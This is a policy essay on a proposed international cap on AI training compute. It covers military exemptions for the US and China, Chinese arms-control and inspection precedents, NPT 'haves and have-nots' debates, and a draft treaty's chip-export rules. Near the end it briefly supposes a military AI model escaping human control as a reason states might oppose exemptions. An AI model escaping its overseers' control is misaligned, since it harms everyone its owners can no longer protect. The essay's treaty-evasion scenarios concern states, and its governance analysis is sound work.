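Military-civil fusion is China's policy of having companies, universities and the armed forces share technology, staff and facilities, so that civilian research strengthens the military and military research helps the economy. The policy has some legal force, because Article 7 of the defence law obliges all enterprises to support and take part in national defence "in accordance with the law".

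The evidence that China's army cooperates with civilian AI firms is stronger than the evidence of how far that cooperation extends. American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment describes a coordinated national strategy to overtake the United States in AI by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief, an American security news site. The site adds that China's centralised system lets the army draw civilian AI firms directly into its modernisation. Its most specific example is DeepSeek, whose technology is now part of the army's effort to modernise military healthcare. This is a military use, but it is weak evidence that DeepSeek trains weapons models.

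The Pentagon has also moved to list Alibaba and Baidu as Chinese military companies. Such a listing reflects the US government's judgement and doesn't show what the companies' chips have been used for. A company can be obliged to support the army and still use nearly all its computing for ordinary customers. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that outsiders have limited knowledge of the models China keeps private, so the gap with American models could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

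An American negotiator could doubt China's line between civilian and military clusters without believing that every Chinese company works for the army. Suppose a treaty exempted military clusters from the cap and China declared three. A cloud company could transfer a fourth cluster and its engineers to the army a year later, and China could truthfully call it military. If the treaty exempted military sites from inspection but not from the cap, the company could move a prohibited training run to one of them and take back the finished model.

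Negotiators could limit the first trick by fixing the list of exempt chips, by serial number, on the day the treaty took effect. The second is harder to stop because a model's parameters can leave a building without any chips moving. Someone would have to check the company's later models and ask how it had trained them.

### Chinese doubts about American companies

Chinese officials could make nearly the same complaint about the United States. The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, and by March 2026 it had cleared Elon Musk's Grok for classified use, according to Dawn (2026), a Pakistani newspaper. Because neither step needed a new law, The Cipher Brief exaggerates when it claims that China can put its technology sector to work for its military tomorrow, while the United States "has to pass a bill first".

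The Cipher Brief also reports that the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud. Therefore, a Chinese inspector could not find the military part of the company's computing by visiting bases. The inspector would have to look at commercial data centres and ask which customers they served, and both OpenAI and the Pentagon would resist that.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic probably made these doubts worse. During their dispute, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the armed forces' contractors to stop doing business with the company. A Chinese official could conclude that American companies have little choice about serving the military. Anthropic won part of its case in court, which a Chinese company could hardly expect to do against its own army. But a Chinese general worried about American capabilities would care more that Anthropic's competitors kept working for the Pentagon.

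In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth declared that the risks of moving too slowly now outweigh those of moving imperfectly. If American negotiators later promised that exempt clusters would train only modest models, Chinese negotiators would have reason to ask why US policy had changed.

### Official positions on military AI

China published its first two arms-control white papers in 1995 and 2005. The November 2025 paper is the first with a full chapter on emerging fields, including cyberspace and AI, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*. The State Council Information Office calls for human control of weapons, compliance with the laws of war and an international system open to every country in the paper's section on military AI, but it proposes no limit on training.

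China promises never to join an AI arms race, but it also says that it is developing military AI according to its security needs and global military trends. These statements are difficult to test together because, if the United States trained larger models, Beijing could do the same and describe this as keeping up with a trend.

The white paper also contains arguments that other states could use against China if it asked to exempt its army from a cap on security grounds. In the paper, the government opposes "exceptionalism, and double standards" in arms control and objects to countries that stretch the concept of national security, though it seems to have American export controls in mind.

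China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, deals mainly with civilian development. It encourages countries to expand their data centres and computing power and to help poorer states do the same. The plan gives little sign that Beijing is preparing to ask others to train less, although a training cap would still allow new data centres.

The Defence Ministry came closer to arguing for a cap in March 2026, soon after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Its spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned that unrestricted military use of AI could lead to "technological runaway", and compared the result to the film *The Terminator*. That argument should apply to every army, including China's. However, Jiang's examples concerned how armed forces use AI, such as letting algorithms decide who lives or dies. The November understanding between Trump and Xi was also about human control.

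China's position on autonomous weapons suggests how its diplomats might define the terms of a training cap. The South China Morning Post's *China, US see the risks AI systems can bring* reports that Beijing describes these weapons as lethal, indiscriminate, impossible to stop once started and able to evolve beyond what people expected. Few armies would want such a weapon, so they would lose little by banning it. If China defined "training run" or "military cluster" as narrowly, it could agree in principle to a cap that covers its armed forces and give up almost nothing.

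### Inspections China has accepted

China has received many international inspections, but mostly at civilian sites. The State Council Information Office says that by the end of 2024 the country had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than any other member. Of these, 508 were at civilian industrial facilities. The government doesn't break down the other 193. Many were probably inspections of chemical weapons that Japanese troops abandoned in China during the Second World War, which would reveal little about whether China would let inspectors into a working weapons laboratory.

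The convention binds China's army, and a challenge inspection could in principle reach any of its bases. But China was among the countries that wanted governments to exhaust other forms of consultation before requesting one. It was similarly cautious in the test-ban talks, where it pressed for a two-thirds vote before inspectors could visit a suspected test site. The final text requires 30 of 51 votes.

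China has since supported parts of the test ban's monitoring system. Five of its radionuclide and seismic stations have been certified since 2016, and a station in Kunming that detects low-frequency sound followed in 2025. These stations can detect an explosion from far away, so the host doesn't have to admit foreigners to a laboratory, whereas a training run gives no comparable signal.

Under nuclear safeguards, China, like the United States, chooses which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. Its policy on disclosing information about its nuclear weapons is more restrictive. According to its white paper on arms control, each country should decide voluntarily how transparent to be, and openness about "intentions and policies" is of the most practical value. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, expects the document to disappoint readers who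 wanted more detail about China's arsenal. Applied to AI, this approach would let Beijing declare that its military models were defensive without reporting the chips that trained them.

However, China has said it supports a binding protocol to verify the Biological Weapons Convention and an internationally verifiable ban on producing nuclear material for weapons. Neither agreement exists, so this support has not yet required China to give anything up.

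### Whether Beijing would want an exemption

China's army has reason to want an exemption from a cap. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. An exemption would fit Chinese law, which already leaves military data to the Central Military Commission. Military-civil fusion could make the exemption unusually valuable, because the army could recruit engineers whose civilian projects the cap had stopped.

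Beijing might fear an American exemption more than it wants its own. The Cipher Brief cites estimates that Chinese open models trail the best American ones by three to seven months. If both armies could train above the ceiling, the country with more advanced chips could train the larger models. China reasoned similarly during the nuclear test-ban talks, when it wanted to prohibit the very small tests that its rivals could perform better. It has also objected to what it sees as special treatment for AUKUS.

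An exemption would be useful to both armies under the strictest proposed cap. China would have more reason to oppose it under the loosest cap, where it would help only a government with the very largest clusters, unless China had secretly built clusters that large or could quickly take them over from companies.

China could also oppose exempting military computing from the cap but demand that it be exempt from inspection. That would fit China's record better than asking to exempt its army from both. In the test-ban talks, it wanted a complete ban on weapons tests but made suspected sites harder to inspect. Its opening position on AI might therefore be to apply the same cap to every army and let each government decide how much foreigners could see. This is an inference from a few cases, and Chinese leaders may regard AI as too important to accept either a cap or inspections.

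Such an offer would be hard to accept in Washington, where even politicians who favour a deal want verification. Lora Saalman, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that the inability to verify compliance would help derail any AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Methods for checking a cluster without reading its data might bring the two sides closer, but the commission would have to trust the equipment.

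Beijing might also ask the United States to go first. On nuclear weapons, it argues that the countries with the largest arsenals have a "special and primary" responsibility to make deep cuts, and that other nuclear powers should join the talks when conditions are ripe. Its diplomats could make the same argument about chips and propose that limits or inspections apply to American military clusters several years before Chinese ones. China's army would then be exempt in practice during those years, even if the agreement contained no national-security exemption.

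A trial inspection would reveal more about Beijing's intentions than another statement of principle. If the commission sent officers to the talks and offered even one small military cluster for a joint test of inspection methods, American negotiators would have some reason to think that China's army could accept a cap.

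## How states outside the leading group would see an exemption

Washington and Beijing could agree on a military exemption between themselves, but a cap would not last long unless other countries joined it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. States excluded from the exemption therefore have some bargaining power, even though they neither lead in AI nor control the supply of advanced chips. The long argument over the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which openly gives some members more rights than others, is the best guide to how they might use it.

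### Nuclear haves and have-nots

The NPT recognises only five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire one. In return, Article VI obliges all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, and the treaty protects each member's right to peaceful nuclear energy.

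Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have disagreed about Article VI for decades. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that governments must both start and conclude disarmament talks. In 2000 the five nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, but all five still have nuclear weapons. An opinion article in InDepthNews describes the undertaking as a solemn legal commitment.

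Most of the complaints come from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries. Its NPT members argue in the *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026) that non-proliferation "derives its legitimacy" from the larger goal of disarmament, and that carrying out Article VI is "neither optional nor conditional". They also say that making the treaty permanent in 1995 did not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons permanently. Negotiators who remember 1995 would probably want any military exemption from a training cap to lapse on a fixed date unless every member agreed to renew it.

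Uganda read the statement at the NPT's 2026 review conference, which ended without an agreed text, according to L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* (2026). It was the third review conference in a row to fail. The argument is much older. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, lists disarmament among the disputes that prevented agreement at the fourth review conference in 1990.

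India refused to join the treaty. A member of its upper house called it "unjust, iniquitous and, most important, discriminatory" in debate (Rajya Sabha, 1995). After India's 1998 nuclear tests, the Government of India told parliament in *Evolution of India's Nuclear Policy* that the country could not accept an "arbitrary division between nuclear haves and have nots". Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister and later foreign minister, titled his defence of the tests *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998).

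India and the Non-Aligned members of the NPT make a similar complaint but want different remedies. The Non-Aligned members want the nuclear powers to disarm, and they call on the four countries outside the treaty to join without nuclear weapons. By 2000, Singh was telling parliament not to expect India to sign unless the treaty recognised it as a nuclear-weapon state, according to Business Standard's *Give India N-Weapon Power Status*.

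Other governments could demand equality under a training cap in two ways. They could insist that the cap bind American and Chinese armed forces, which would also make the cap safer, or ask for the same exemption for their own forces, which would leave more large training runs outside the cap.

### What governments have said about access to AI

Recent joint statements on AI by developing countries concern access much more than limits. The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the first global AI summit in the Global South, as Nolan reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The summit's declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), recognises the importance of affordable access to AI resources so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy AI". It also takes note of a voluntary charter on spreading those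 resources more widely.

The ministry lists 90 countries that endorsed the declaration, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Twelve of the countries are in Africa and 13 are in Latin America or the Caribbean. The United States, China and Russia also endorsed it, which was easy because the text does not require anyone to supply chips. Pakistan, Nigeria, South Africa and Argentina are not on the list, but that does not prove they objected. About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

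Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) found that the main speakers focused on sovereignty and "AI for all". The business newsletter EnterpriseAM described the summit as offering developing countries a way to build their own technology instead of only using American products.

The Non-Aligned Movement came closer to addressing the military question at the NPT conference. It expressed grave concern about nuclear powers' use of AI in the systems that command their weapons and asked for full human control, but it did not ask those countries to train smaller models.

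None of these governments was discussing a training cap, so their views on one can only be inferred. A government that wants to develop AI would probably see a low cap as a loss, and would resent it more if foreign armies could exceed it. A government that mainly wants AI for hospitals and schools might care much less, particularly if it could keep running existing models.

### What exempting the leading armies would undo

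A cap without a military exemption would be fairer than the NPT, under which the nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to negotiate about them later. Under such a cap, American and Chinese companies would have to stop their largest training runs immediately, while most excluded states would give up something they were not yet doing. The leading countries would make the largest immediate sacrifice, although they would keep the models they had already trained.

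Exempting their armed forces would remove much of that sacrifice. Companies would still lose business, but the two governments could keep training larger models, perhaps with engineers from the same companies. The arrangement would lack even an equivalent of Article VI unless negotiators added a promise to end the exemption.

Excluded states could also lose security. Suppose an American or Chinese intelligence agency trained an exempt model to break into foreign networks. A small country's foreign ministry would be an easy target, and the cap would prevent the country from training a comparable model to defend itself. The country could still buy protection from an ally, but it would depend on one of the governments that had an exemption.

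An exemption only from inspection, with the training cap still in force, would weaken the objection that the rules discriminate against states outside the leading group. It would not remove that objection, because inspectors could examine a laboratory in Brazil but not one in New Mexico.

### What the draft treaty offers everyone else

The draft by Scher and colleagues partly answers the discrimination objection because it applies the ceiling to every party, including the United States and China. Its decision-making rules answer the objection much less well, because those two countries are the only initial members of the Executive Council and each has a veto. Scher and colleagues say that the Council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members.

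Other parties could attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. They could join the Council's discussions only if it selected them, but the Council's members would pay for the whole regular budget. A poor country with no plans to train large models might find that a reasonable exchange.

The draft also uses access to chips as an incentive to join.

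| Product | Sale to another party | Sale to a country outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | presumed approved, but tracked | presumed denied |
| Equipment for making AI chips | requires the Council's consensus | presumed denied |
| Other advanced chips | unrestricted | requires authorisation |

The draft defines an advanced chip as one made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which includes the processors in ordinary phones. Staying outside could therefore disrupt much more than a country's AI industry. Outsiders could still rent monitored AI chips in a member country's data centres, though Scher and colleagues suggest members could ban this too if necessary.

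The rule on chip-manufacturing equipment would probably annoy ambitious members most. The Non-Aligned Movement claims a sovereign right to a full national nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making reactor fuel at home. A country that claimed the same right for chips could buy chips under the draft, but it would need the consent of the United States and China to buy the machines that make them. If those two countries had also exempted their own armed forces from the cap, they would be limiting other members' chip industries while escaping limits themselves.

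As a last resort, the draft would also let signatories use sabotage or bombing against a non-signatory that appeared to be building superintelligence. The Non-Aligned Movement already regards any attack on a peaceful nuclear facility as a grave violation of international law. Its members might view an attack on a data centre the same way, and would find such an attack harder to excuse if American and Chinese military laboratories could legally do the same work.

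### Why some states might accept an exemption

Many governments outside the leading group have armies that want better AI, and some might welcome an exemption open to everyone. Whether they could use it would depend on the ceiling. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price and 40% utilisation, a government would need roughly the following to exceed each proposed ceiling within a year.

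| Ceiling | H100-equivalents needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | $2.5 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | $25 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | $2.5 billion |

Buildings, electricity and engineers would add to these costs. Even so, almost any defence ministry could afford to exceed the lowest ceiling, while exceeding the highest would require spending more on chips than many countries spend on defence in a year. An exemption open to all states would therefore be fairest under a low ceiling, but it would also do the most damage there.

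A regional power would also have to consider its neighbours. India might like an exemption for its own forces, but Pakistan would have the same right. Indian officials might accept this if they thought India would win the resulting race, but otherwise they might prefer a cap that bound both armies.

Other states could care more about safety and access than about equal status. A country that doesn't want to train a large model loses little by promising not to, and it gains if its neighbours make the same promise. Many governments seem to have reasoned this way about nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly endorsed the NPT in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, as IDSA's *NPT@50* recounts, even though the treaty favoured five countries.

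The comparison with the NPT is limited because an AI accident could happen against its owner's wishes. Countries without nuclear weapons joined the NPT knowing roughly what the five nuclear powers' arsenals could do, and deterrence gave those powers strong reasons not to use them. If a military AI model escaped human control, its owner's intentions would not protect anyone. A government that joined the cap because it feared such an accident would have good reason to oppose the exemption, even if it accepted unequal treatment of states.

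### Whether unfairness costs a treaty members

The NPT has 191 members, so an unequal treaty can attract almost every country. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the same rules for everyone, has about as many. But India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the NPT and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal and built them too. A training cap could also fail because of one outsider with enough chips, even if it had 190 members.

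India provides the most direct comparison, because it refused to join the NPT but was an original member of the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The Indian government described this as consistent with its support for universal and non-discriminatory disarmament. Joining the chemical convention also required India to declare and destroy a stockpile that it had denied having, so its support for equal treaties required some sacrifice. But India had less to lose by giving up chemical weapons than by giving up a nuclear option, which China's nuclear arsenal made much more valuable. Fairness is also only one consideration for states. Egypt joined the unequal NPT but has stayed out of the equal chemical convention, largely because of Israel's nuclear weapons.

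Archival evidence suggests that India's complaint that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was unfair was partly a pretext. *NPT@50* examines three Indian government documents from April 1968, including a note by M.A. Husain, one of the country's disarmament negotiators. Husain privately thought it difficult to justify putting disarmament measures in a treaty about the spread of nuclear weapons. He still recommended that India keep complaining that the nuclear powers could enlarge their own arsenals, because the complaint would help "justify our decision not to sign". A committee of senior officials then decided that India should vote for improvements to the treaty's disarmament terms but say that they did not go far enough.

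These documents are better evidence of how India presented its refusal than of why it refused. The government had earlier asked the nuclear powers for security guarantees, and in its 1998 account it blamed their failure to provide them. Still, the documents suggest that dropping a military exemption would not bring every critic into a cap, because a government that has already decided to keep its options open can always find another fault in the text.

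It is even harder to tell whether resentment makes members cheat. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned that it was "simply wrong" for nuclear powers to assume that others would keep their promises while disarmament stalled (IPS, 2026). Yet most of the governments that complain about the NPT still obey it. Iraq and North Korea violated it, but their conflicts with other countries probably explain more than any disappointment over Article VI. To separate the effect of resentment from that of such conflicts, researchers would have to compare many treaties and account for each country's enemies and allies.

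Resentment may do more damage when a treaty's rules have to be tightened. Brazil has long declined to adopt the IAEA's voluntary protocol on wider inspections, and has linked further restrictions to progress on disarmament. A training cap would need new rules much more often than the NPT, because better algorithms would keep making small training runs more powerful. The Council in the draft treaty could lower the ceiling without asking other members, but they would still have to enforce the new limit at home.

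An unpopular exemption could also make the leading states less worried about their reputations. Finke thinks a good reputation would be especially valuable if countries with and without advanced AI kept gaining from trade with each other. But if excluded states already thought the treaty was unfair, they might be slower to condemn or punish a violation by a privileged member.

### Staying out, bargaining or building chips

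A state that objected to the exemption could refuse to join, as India did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Prime Minister Indira Gandhi warned India's parliament in 1968 that refusing might mean "the stoppage of aid". Supplier countries restricted nuclear trade with India after its 1974 test, but in 2008 they lifted many of those restrictions even though India had still not joined. A very large country could perhaps wait 34 years for better terms, but a small one would have less to offer. AI chips also typically last only a few years, so an outsider that couldn't replace them would soon fall behind.

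Letting a holdout keep its privileges would anger countries that had joined the cap. The Non-Aligned Movement wants NPT members to refuse nuclear trade with countries outside the treaty until they accept full inspections, even though this would apply to India, one of the movement's best-known members. A government that had given up large training runs under a cap would have a similar complaint if a holdout could train freely and still buy chips.

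Regional military powers would be more likely to join and demand the same exemption. The United States would find it awkward to refuse an ally, and each exemption it granted would give a neighbouring country a reason to ask for its own. Thirty exempt clusters would also be much harder for intelligence agencies to watch than two.

States with little interest in military AI could ask for compensation, most obviously chips or guaranteed time on foreign computers, which would fit the demands at New Delhi. But access to someone else's technology may not satisfy a country that wants its own. During the NPT negotiations, the United States proposed selling other countries nuclear explosions for civilian engineering so that they would not need their own explosives. India's negotiator called such proposals "atomic apartheid". An offer to rent out large American models could provoke the same reaction.

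Excluded states could also ask for protection from the exempt models. The Non-Aligned Movement wants nuclear powers to make a binding promise never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries without them. The owners of exempt models could similarly promise not to use them against members that obey the cap, but this promise would be hard to enforce because the victim of a cyberattack might never learn which model helped plan it.

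States outside the leading group would have stronger leverage if they hosted chips. Scher and colleagues mention moving important AI hardware to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew from the treaty. A country such as Kenya or Uruguay would then hold something the leading states wanted. But armed forces would be very unlikely to put their clusters on foreign soil, so a military exemption would keep the most important machines out of the hosts' reach.

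The last option is to build a domestic chip supply. EnterpriseAM reports $250 billion in pledges for AI infrastructure in India, but data centres that run on imported chips would not make the country independent. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that those processors require. Few countries could reproduce that supply chain, and the draft treaty would deny outsiders the equipment they would need to do so.

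A state might not need chips of that quality. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a training run that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about a ninth as much in two years. A state whose chips were a tenth as fast could then train a model of the same ability in about the same time, with the same number of chips. The draft's ban on the research behind such gains would not bind a state that had stayed out of the agreement.
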